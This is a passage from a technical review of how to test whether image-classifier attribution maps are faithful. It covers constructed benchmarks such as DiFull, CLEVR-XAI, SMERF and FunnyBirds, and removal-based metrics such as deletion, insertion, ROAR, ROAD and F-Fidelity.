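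### When the explanation is part of the model

Some models produce an explanation as part of making a prediction. An attention network, for example, may compute a map of weights and use it to combine information from different parts of the image. Jin and colleagues place such models in the first case, where only the model changes. They count the learned weights as part of the model and the procedure for reading them out as the explainer, but acknowledge that this division is artificial. A researcher can't try a different built-in map on the same model, because changing the map can change the prediction.

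A built-in map isn't automatically faithful, and Jin and colleagues write that models with such maps need explicit validation too. Suppose a model multiplies a value for each region by that region's attention weight and adds up the results. Here are two versions of this model for the class "baseball bat".

| | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, bat | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
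| Version A, background | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| Version B, bat | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Version B, background | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

Both versions give the photograph a score of 3.9, and the background contributes 3 of that. Version A's attention map peaks on the background and misses in the pointing game, while version B's peaks on the bat and scores a hit. Training on annotations could turn A into B by raising the bat's attention weight and adjusting the values to compensate. The localization score would improve, but the model would rely on the background as much as before.

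A controlled comparison could detect this. A researcher would train the same architecture twice, from the same starting weights and on the same images, but add the penalty for disagreeing with annotations in only one run. The researcher would then score each model's built-in map. To measure how much each model's prediction depends on the annotated region, the researcher would replace that region and, separately, a control region of equal size, as Han and Kim did for the ventricle.

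| Localization score of the built-in map | Dependence on the annotated region | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model relies more on the region, and the map reflects it |
| Rises | Unchanged | The map has changed more than the model's reliance |
| Unchanged | Rises | The model relies more on the region, but the map doesn't show it |

In the bat example, if covering a region doesn't change the attention weights, covering the bat lowers the score by 0.9 in both versions, so the change from A to B belongs in the second row. The researcher would need to repeat the comparison with several sets of starting weights, because scores can vary between runs. In the bottle study, ConvNeXt-T's mean activation score had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across five runs on photographs alone, far larger than most of the gains from the attention term.

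The comparison measures the effect of training on annotations within one architecture. It can't rank the built-in explanations of different architectures, because the architectures may also use different parts of the image.

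## When is a localization score a fair test of an explainer?

A localization score is a fair test of an explainer when the marked region is the part of the image the model uses, and the experimenter knows this without relying on a map. Experimenters rarely know this for ordinary photographs, but they can build the images, labels or model so that only a known region can affect the answer. Researchers have done this in several ways, some with much stronger guarantees than others.

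### Photographs in a grid

In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) used the edges of whole photographs instead of human-drawn boxes. They joined nine small photographs into a 3-by-3 grid, with no class appearing twice, and made a map for each class in the grid.

This grid pointing game scores a map like the energy-based pointing game, but it counts only positive importance and uses the grid cell of the named class instead of the box. Its chance level is known, since a uniform map scores exactly 1/9. A blob in the middle of the grid does no better on average, because the correct photograph is equally often in any of the nine cells. A map also gets credit for marking areas outside the object, such as the caption beside a horse or the water around a duck, because they lie inside the correct cell.

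Böhle and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified confidently on their own, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class. But a cell may also contain evidence for another class in the grid. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified both photographs correctly when they were shown separately. In the grid, the features of the second dog affected the score for the first breed, so a map that correctly marked both dogs would get a lower localization score.

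### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues solved this by changing the network. Normally, the convolutional layers process the whole grid together, and every position contributes to each class score. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classification step. Whatever the network has learned, this architecture prevents the score for the dog in the top left corner from depending on the other photographs, so any importance the explainer assigns outside that corner is an error. A milder setting, DiPart, separates only the final steps, so features near a border can still affect the neighboring cell's score.

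They tested two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 2-by-2 grids and 2,000 maps per explainer in each setting. In the disconnected grids, they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. An explainer that merely finds things resembling the class will mark both photographs, although only one can affect the network's score for that class.

| Explainer | Ordinary grid | Fully disconnected grid |
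|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods, applied to the pixels | Close to chance | Near-perfect |
| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, applied to the last convolutional layer | About as good as Grad-CAM | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer | Good | Worse, because it marks both photographs of the repeated class |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

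(Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel or feature. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.)

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradient over the whole feature map. Suppose a map has a value of 4 on each of two dogs, and the gradient is 1 in the top left cell and 0 in the other three. The average gradient is 1/4, so both dogs get an importance of 1, and only half of the map's total is in the correct cell. Multiplying by the gradient at each position instead gives 4 for the dog in the top left cell and 0 for the other. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging, didn't have this problem.

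How often Grad-CAM makes this error in practice is a separate question. In an ordinary network with the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient of the class score is the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Disconnecting the grid makes the gradients differ from one position to another.

DiFull can prove that an explainer has made an error, but even a perfect score doesn't prove that its map is right. The gradient through a missing connection is zero, so a gradient map can't mark a disconnected photograph. The map would therefore score 100% even if its values inside the correct cell were noise. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge a map inside that cell.

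Experiments by Rao and colleagues also show that comparisons on the ordinary grid can be unfair to some explainers. Grad-CAM usually explains only the steps after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network, starting from the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied the explainers to the same layers, some of the apparent differences between them disappeared. On one of the networks, blurring the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients raised their score above Grad-CAM's.

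### A question that picks out the object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used questions to determine which region of an image is relevant. They generated 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple solids on a grey surface. A program then wrote questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and recorded which object each question was about. The correct mask for a scene depends on the question, so an explainer that marks whatever stands out will often be wrong.

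The model, a network that combines a question with features of the image, answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored maps only for its correct answers. They measured the share of each map's importance that fell on the relevant object and the share that fell on any object in the scene. A third score, rank accuracy, is the share of the map's N highest pixels that lie on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object.

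| Explainer | Share on the relevant object | Share on any object | Rank accuracy, relevant object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

(SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.)

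Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough measure of how well each explainer distinguishes the relevant object from the others. Integrated Gradients was the best at avoiding the background, but only about 73% of the importance it assigned to objects fell on the relevant one. The figure was about 81% for Guided Backprop and about 28% for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's low scores partly reflect the size of the objects. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about objects that covered at least 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. The scores also depend on settings that Arras and colleagues chose using the benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when its path started from an image of average color, but 0.27 when it started from a black image. Someone who had no known answers to check an explanation against couldn't choose the setting this way.

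Using the object as the correct answer is best justified for questions about color, because the program assigns colors at random. A model that reliably names an object's color must therefore have got it from that object. Arras and colleagues found that restricting the test to color questions hardly changed the scores, with a gain of at most 0.02 for the best three explainers. They took this as evidence that the model also focuses on the relevant object when answering other questions.

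That check is indirect because it compares maps with masks instead of measuring what happens to the answer when an object changes. It also can't show that the model uses only the relevant object. The network has to distinguish the tiny cyan sphere from the other objects to find it, and may use their features. The network could also judge a shape from its shadow, which the masks exclude, as Arras and colleagues point out. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean 15% of the map's importance is misplaced.

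### When several objects decide the answer

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built a benchmark, SMERF, to test explainers on models that rely on several objects together, such as a baseball bat detector that relies on a hitter and a glove. Its images are small and black, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of the three can be absent, which makes 12 kinds of image.

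In each of seven tasks, a rule determines the label. These are three of the rules:

| Task | The label is 1 when |
|---|---|
| Simple | The large box is present |
| Complex, both boxes needed | The large box and the small box are both present |
| Complex, conditional | The large box and the small box are both present, or the large box is absent and the letter is B |

In the conditional task, the large box determines which of the other two features matters. Only the small box matters if the large box is present, and only the letter matters if it is absent.

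Kim and colleagues trained a network on each task, then tested it on new images of each kind separately. Because some kinds differ by only one object, they could check whether adding or removing that object changed the network's answer as the rule required. In the two simple tasks, the networks were 100% accurate on every kind of image. In the five complex tasks, accuracy ranged from 90% to 100% depending on the kind. The guarantee that the network follows the rule is therefore slightly weaker for the complex tasks.

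They then tested ten leading explainers, some in several versions. A map counted as successful if more than half of its importance was on the objects that the rule made relevant. In the simple tasks, most explainers met this standard on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and its older relative Deconvnet did not. Even the better explainers did worse when irrelevant objects were present, although the rule was the same.

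All the explainers did worse in the complex tasks. The best, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, had average scores close to the 50% standard. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every kind of image in a complex task, and only in one of the five tasks. The networks for the complex tasks had more layers, which could have contributed to the decline, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with two standard network designs, AlexNet and VGG16.

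The conditional task shows why an average score can be misleading. Most explainers succeeded when the letter determined the label and the small box was the only distractor. All of them failed when the large box was present and the letter was irrelevant, and many of the failed maps gave more importance to the letter than to the box. An explainer that tends to mark the letter regardless of the rule would produce the same pattern, so success in the first case doesn't show that an explainer's maps reflect how the network computed the label.

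Maps from Integrated Gradients also looked much the same across the seven tasks, with nearly every object highlighted. Someone who wanted to know which rule the network had learned couldn't tell from these maps.

In SMERF's conditional task, an image with the large box but no small box has the label 0 because the small box is missing. The correct map marks only the large box, since a missing object has no pixels to mark. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a limit of attribution maps in general.

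The SMERF rankings only partly agree with those from CLEVR-XAI. LRP and Integrated Gradients did comparatively well in both. Arras and colleagues count Guided Backprop among their most accurate explainers, but it failed even the simple tasks in SMERF. Grad-CAM was the weakest explainer in CLEVR-XAI but did reasonably well on those simple tasks. A high rank on one constructed benchmark therefore doesn't show that an explainer is good in general.

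### Removing a bird's beak

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured each region's importance by testing the trained model instead of inferring it from a rule. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. Because a computer renders the birds, it can redraw the same picture without the beak. A part's importance is how much the model's score for the species drops when that part is missing.

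Hesse and colleagues randomly removed parts from the birds in half of the training images so that the network would be familiar with birds that had missing parts. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the researchers counted all of those species as correct.

They scored each map by adding up its values on each of the five parts and comparing the ranking of the totals with the ranking of the measured drops. The table shows the average rank correlation for four explainers on three networks, calculated from the published scores.

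| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The best explainer was different for each network, although the differences on ResNet-50 are too small to mean much. For the two explainers that Hesse and colleagues retested, these correlations changed by up to about 0.06 between two training runs. The difference between 0.58 and 0.12 for RISE is far larger.

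The explainers were better at identifying important parts than at ranking them. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, VGG16 still classified 92% of the birds the same way. They suggest that the ranking results may be weaker because the explainers get relative importance wrong, or because a single score for each part is too simple to describe what the network does.

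The second possibility also affects the measured drops. Removing one part at a time shows its full contribution only if the parts act independently, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. In this dataset, several parts can carry the same information. There are nine kinds of tail and six kinds of wings, so with 50 species chosen at random, a species shares both its tail and its wings with fewer than one other species on average. A network that recognizes a bird from these two parts might show only a small drop when the beak is removed, even if it would have used the beak in a picture without the tail.

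Another of their tests measures localization, made fair by checking the model first. They chose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. If the bird had the beak and feet of one species and the tail and wings of the other, the map for the first species should favor the beak and feet. They kept an image only if removing the parts confirmed that the network used each pair as evidence for the matching species. Grad-CAM was right 93% of the time on VGG16 but 48% on the transformer, about what guessing would give.

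### Can the model still find a shortcut?

A synthetic task doesn't force a model to use the whole region the experimenter intended. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles over crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The correct map covers the shape. The paper argues that the models must be using the shape and not the background because they are about 99% accurate.

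High accuracy is good evidence that a network relies on the shapes only if the backgrounds are unrelated to them. Even then, the network might recognize a square from one corner. A faithful map would highlight only that corner and have a low IoU with the whole square, just as a map that highlights only a dog's face has a low IoU with the whole dog.

A model can also use pixels that carry no information about the class. Suppose pixel $a$ contains a signal $s$ plus some noise $n$, and pixel $b$ contains only the noise. The label depends on the signal, so $b$ alone is useless for predicting it. But a good model can use $b$ to remove the noise:

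$$f=a-b=(s+n)-n=s$$

Statisticians call $b$ a suppressor variable. Changing $b$ changes the model's output, so a faithful map has to mark it. But if the experimenter bases the correct answer on the location of the class signal, only $a$ counts as relevant.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests explainers on two sets of images designed with suppressors in mind. One set, XAI-TRIS, has Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds, and only the pixels of the shape count as important. The other consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. These are fair tests of an explainer meant to show where the class information is, but they can be unfair if the explainer is meant to show what the model used, because a model that subtracts background noise uses the background.

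*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explainers, deals with the problem by using handcrafted models. The paper points out that answers derived from synthetic data may not match a trained model, because training is imperfect and different models can fit the same data. With a handcrafted model, the experimenter can work out the correct answer from the weights, as with the invented bat classifier. But trained networks may be much messier, so an explainer that succeeds on a handcrafted model may still fail on them.

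The paper goes too far in arguing that such answers can be trusted only with handcrafted models. DiFull guarantees that certain photographs can't affect a trained network's output, and Hesse and colleagues directly measured each bird part's effect on trained networks. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) says that this kind of intervention on parts is highly faithful to the model's decision process. Neither method requires assuming that the model learned the intended rule.

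### Do the results carry over to photographs?

When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the letters and boxes, scores generally fell. Every explainer now scored far below the 50% standard on the kinds of image where it did worst, even in the simple tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that SMERF gives a rough, optimistic upper limit on how well an explainer will do in more complicated settings.

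Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, found that real backgrounds and textured body parts made little difference to their analysis, and left them out for simplicity. The choice of score may explain part of this difference. In SMERF, any importance on the background lowers the share on the relevant objects. The rank correlation in FunnyBirds compares only the five body parts, so a noisier background needn't affect it.

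If simple scenes set an upper limit on how well an explainer can do, as Kim and colleagues describe, then failure on them is more informative than success. That is reasonable when an explainer can't follow a rule involving two boxes, because real models may combine many more features. It is less convincing when the failure comes from the layout of the scene. Grad-CAM scored low in CLEVR-XAI partly because the objects were small, which isn't a problem in a photograph of a dog that fills half the frame.

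Some constructed benchmarks use real images with controlled content. The 2026 framework's review describes composites made by pasting objects from COCO photographs onto photographs of places. Each composite is labeled for both its object and its scene. A researcher can train one classifier on each set of labels and explain both on the same picture. If the explainer is sensitive to the difference, the object classifier's map should give the object more importance than the scene classifier's map does. The brain scans with artificial lesions similarly combine a known addition with a realistic background.

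These images are more realistic than boxes on a black square, but what they guarantee still depends on what the models learned. An object classifier might use the unnatural edge where the object was pasted, and a scene classifier might use the object if certain objects appear more often in certain scenes. The experimenter can check for the second problem by pasting the same object into other scenes and recording whether the scene classifier's answer changes. Composites also mostly test simple reasoning. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks of this kind covered models that rely on a single region, the case in which the explainers in SMERF did best.

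Hesse and colleagues recommend using both controlled tests and benchmarks on natural images. In a controlled test, the experimenter can identify an explainer's errors with some confidence. Natural images show whether the explainer still works on the kind of picture people need explained, but the experimenter usually has no correct map to check the explainer's map against.

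## How can faithfulness be measured without an annotation?

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph, but anyone who can run the classifier can alter the photograph and record how the output changes. Han and Kim did this with the ventricle, which experts had already traced. An experimenter can test an explainer without a tracing by removing the parts of the photograph that its map marks as important. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly.

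Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores, deletion and insertion.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion has four steps:

1. Record the classifier's probability for the predicted class on the original photograph.
2. Black out the pixels with the highest values in the map, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability each time.
3. Continue until the whole picture is black.
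4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, most important first. Here a large area is good.

The invented bat classifier adds 1 for the bat, 3 for the hitter and 2 for the glove. Removing the hitter lowers its score from 6 to 3, while removing the bat lowers it only to 5. The table shows the scores as deletion continues for the true map and the bat-only map. The bat-only map gives the hitter, the glove and the background the same value, so its column averages the scores over every order in which they could be removed.

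| Parts removed | True map (hitter, glove, bat, background) | Bat-only map (bat, then the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 1.75 | 3.25 |

The true map scores clearly better than the bat-only map on deletion, although it scored worse on both localization measures. Insertion ranks the two maps the same way, with areas of 4.25 for the true map and 2.75 for the bat-only map. The two tests always give the same ranking when the model is a plain sum, because at each step insertion has restored what deletion has removed, so the two curves always add up to 6.

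Real networks don't simply add up the evidence from each part of an image, so deletion and insertion can disagree about the same map. A classifier might be fully confident of "dog" if it can see either the face or the body. Blacking out the face would then have no effect, while restoring the face alone would bring back full confidence. A map that marks the face would look useless in the first steps of deletion and perfect in insertion. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar case, in which a marked region and the rest of the image are each enough for the right answer. Deletion gives the map a poor score even though the region it marks is sufficient evidence for the model.

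Both scores also depend only on the order of the values in the map. A map of (2, 100, 3, 0) for the bat classifier would get the same scores as the true map, (1, 3, 2, 0), although it attributes 95% of the total to the hitter. Singh and colleagues compare two masks for an image of a digit, one covering 25% of the image and the other 89%, and both have a deletion score of 0.118. They propose a score that subtracts the share of the image that a map marks, which gives the two masks very different results (0.617 and −0.019). This correction assumes that the model's evidence is compact, so it would lower the score of a faithful map of an AI-image detector that uses traces spread over the whole picture.

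The choice of replacement pixels matters too. Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred starting image for insertion because a restored patch on a plain background can create a new object (an oval patch might look like a balloon). For deletion they use a constant color, which makes the probability fall faster, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

RISE, introduced in the same paper as these tests, had the best scores of the four explainers compared on ImageNet. With ResNet50, it scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE computes its maps by masking images, so a test that masks images may suit it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the sliding-window method also masks images, one square at a time, and it had the worst scores on both tests.

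### Retraining after removal

A classifier trained only on intact photographs may fail on a damaged one because the damage is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant color. A network with 76.68% accuracy on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly. When they trained a new network on photographs damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar damage.

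Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explainer makes a map for every training and test image. The experimenter then replaces the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average color and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the explainer found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and compared every explainer with a random ranking of pixels and with a filter that only finds edges.

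Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad's averaging didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. Without retraining, the three basic methods had appeared to work, because removing their top pixels made accuracy fall steeply.

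#### A different model

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the network being tested is then no longer the one that the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, the original network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may carry the same information.

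Suppose ROAR is used to test an explainer that faithfully marks the caption the horse classifier relied on. After the captions are removed, the retrained classifier can learn to recognize the horses, so accuracy may hardly fall and the explainer gets a poor score. An explainer that marked the horses instead would probably do better, since only about a fifth of the horse photographs had a caption that the retrained classifier could use. ROAR would then score the unfaithful map higher, as the pointing game does.

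Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar difficulty. They generated examples with 16 features according to

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so four features contain the signal, while all 16 share the noise $\eta$. The researchers then removed the 12 features without signal first, as the worst possible explainer would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone, which they count as the correct result.

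It is correct if the question is which features contain information about the label. But a least-squares model, the kind they used, will generally also give weight to the other 12 features, as suppressor variables that help it cancel the shared noise. Removing them damages the original model's calculation, so the fall without retraining partly reflects what that model used. Retraining hides this dependence because the new model learns to cancel the noise with the remaining features.

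### Holes that give away the class

Retraining also lets a network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer identifies the object's pixels, and removing them leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the class from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good explainer fails the test.

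They measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network only on the masks, the black-and-white patterns showing which pixels an explainer selected. This network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD, makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little random noise:

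$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbors})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors})$$

If some neighbors are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues then checked whether eight explainers ranked the same way when they removed the most important pixels first and when they removed the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. With the new fill, it was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining nearly irrelevant, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original model, which cuts the time to evaluate one explainer from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

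Consistency isn't proof that the ranking is right. Two removal orders could share a bias and agree because of it, and Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found evidence of one. They blurred finished attribution maps before passing them to the two benchmarks. The blur uses no information about the classifier, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can't add any:

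$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another, $Z$ is the model and the explainer, $X$ is the image, $A$ is the original map, and $\tilde A$ is the blurred map. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

Blurring can legitimately improve a map. If the map consists of noisy measurements, averaging neighboring values can bring its ranking closer to the truth without adding information. But Song and colleagues also compared two ways of removing pixels without consulting the model. Removing half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing half as a single random rectangle left it with 28%. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps with large connected regions, regardless of which pixels the model used.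 Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may come from the shape of the maps.

### Making the model used to gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) leave the holes unfilled and continue training a copy of the classifier on images with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle the holes. No explainer chooses the missing parts used in training, so they can't leak the class, and the same retrained copy can be used to test every explainer in the comparison.

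The test then removes only a random sample of the pixels that a map marks, and never more than the copy saw missing in training. If the map marks $s$ of an image's $n$ pixels, the experimenter intends to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and the training gaps covered at most a share $\beta$ of the image, the fraction actually removed is

$$\alpha^{+}=\min\!\left(\alpha,\;\frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

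If an image has 100 patches, training gaps cover at most 10 patches, and a map marks 40, then removing half of the marked patches would take out 20. The cap of 10 therefore reduces the fraction of marked patches removed to a quarter.

To find out which metric works best, Zheng and colleagues made maps of known relative quality. They started from an explainer's map and replaced increasing amounts of it with random noise, which gave six versions. A good metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well four metrics did this when they removed the most important pixels. The values are rank correlations, with signs set so that 1 means the right order and −1 means the reverse. R-Fidelity also removes a random sample of the marked pixels, but it tests the original model without further training.

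| Images and explainer | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR both scored the noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity was the only metric with a positive correlation in every row. R-Fidelity did equally well in three of the four rows, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing less. The extra training made a difference only in the hardest case. When the metrics kept the most important pixels and removed the rest, all four ranked the maps correctly.

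The noise test assumes that the starting map is good, because adding noise to an uninformative map wouldn't make it worse. It also shows only that a metric can distinguish a map from a noisy copy of itself. Users more often have to choose between two clean-looking maps from different explainers, such as one that marks the hitter and one that marks the bat.

Singh and colleagues object that F-Fidelity still alters the model it is supposed to test. One way to avoid this is to train the classifier on images with gaps from the beginning, then explain and test that same classifier, as Hesse and colleagues did with their cartoon birds. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

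### Randomizing the model

The tests so far damage the image, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed damaging the model instead. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change a faithful map. The experimenter can randomize all the weights at once, randomize them layer by layer, or randomize only one layer. A second test compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

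In the bat classifier, for example, the gradients are the weights, (1, 3, 2, 0). If we replace the weights with random ones, (2, 0, 1, 3), the gradient map becomes (2, 0, 1, 3) too. An edge detector applied to the photograph would produce the same picture before and after the change, because it doesn't use the weights.

Wang and colleagues report in their review that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backprop's maps stayed similar even after the whole network was randomized, while plain gradient maps changed a great deal. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a coarser class map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both methods "essentially edge detectors". *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method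 that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. An explainer could assign each part of the photograph the weight of the next part, giving (3, 2, 0, 1) for the bat classifier. This map changes whenever the weights change, so it passes, but it ranks the bat first and the glove last. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore treats the test as a necessary condition that even a simple explainer should meet.

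A failed sanity check is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a map from a trained network will outline it, and a map from a random network may do the same because the edges are there. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the trained network's map is correct.

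The study therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backprop now passed. Its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. This fits its good results on the CLEVR-XAI questions, where the correct object also changes with the task. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop may still be unreliable on ordinary photographs, where a user often can't tell whether a sharp outline reflects the network or only the picture.

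### Do the metrics agree?

Deletion and insertion often rank explainers in different orders, although two metrics that both measure faithfulness should rank them similarly. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports both metrics on ImageNet. These are the average scores of seven explainers, with the best in bold.

| Explainer | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
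|---|---|---|
| RISE | **0.50** | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| LRP | 0.28 | **0.014** |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | **0.014** |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

(XRAI scores whole regions of the image. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference image back through the network.)

The deletion and insertion rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this is because deletion favors sharp maps, while insertion favors more spread-out maps, which restore more of the helpful surroundings early. The paper prefers deletion because deletion's first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image.

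A map with scattered peaks can do well on deletion even if those peaks don't mark anything important, because Hooker and colleagues showed that scattered random damage is enough to ruin the accuracy of a network that hasn't been retrained on damaged images. ROAR, by contrast, gives higher scores to maps that highlight connected regions. An explainer's ranking can therefore depend on the texture of its maps as well as on their faithfulness.

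Tomsett and colleagues had already compared several metrics that don't retrain the model in 2020. According to Rong and colleagues, they found "an alarmingly low agreement". They also borrowed a way of checking a metric from psychological testing, which Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, developed further. It treats each image as a judge who ranks the explainers, and asks whether the judges agree. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

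$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If the images disagree half as much as random rankings would, alpha is 0.5. A value near zero means that the average ranking says almost nothing about which explainer will do best on the next photograph.

Fresz and colleagues add a second check. Since the model stays the same, a metric should give poor scores to the same images whichever explainer is being tested. They apply both checks to scores for mosaics of four photographs, similar to the grids Rao and colleagues used, but not to deletion or insertion. The checks would work for any metric that scores single images.

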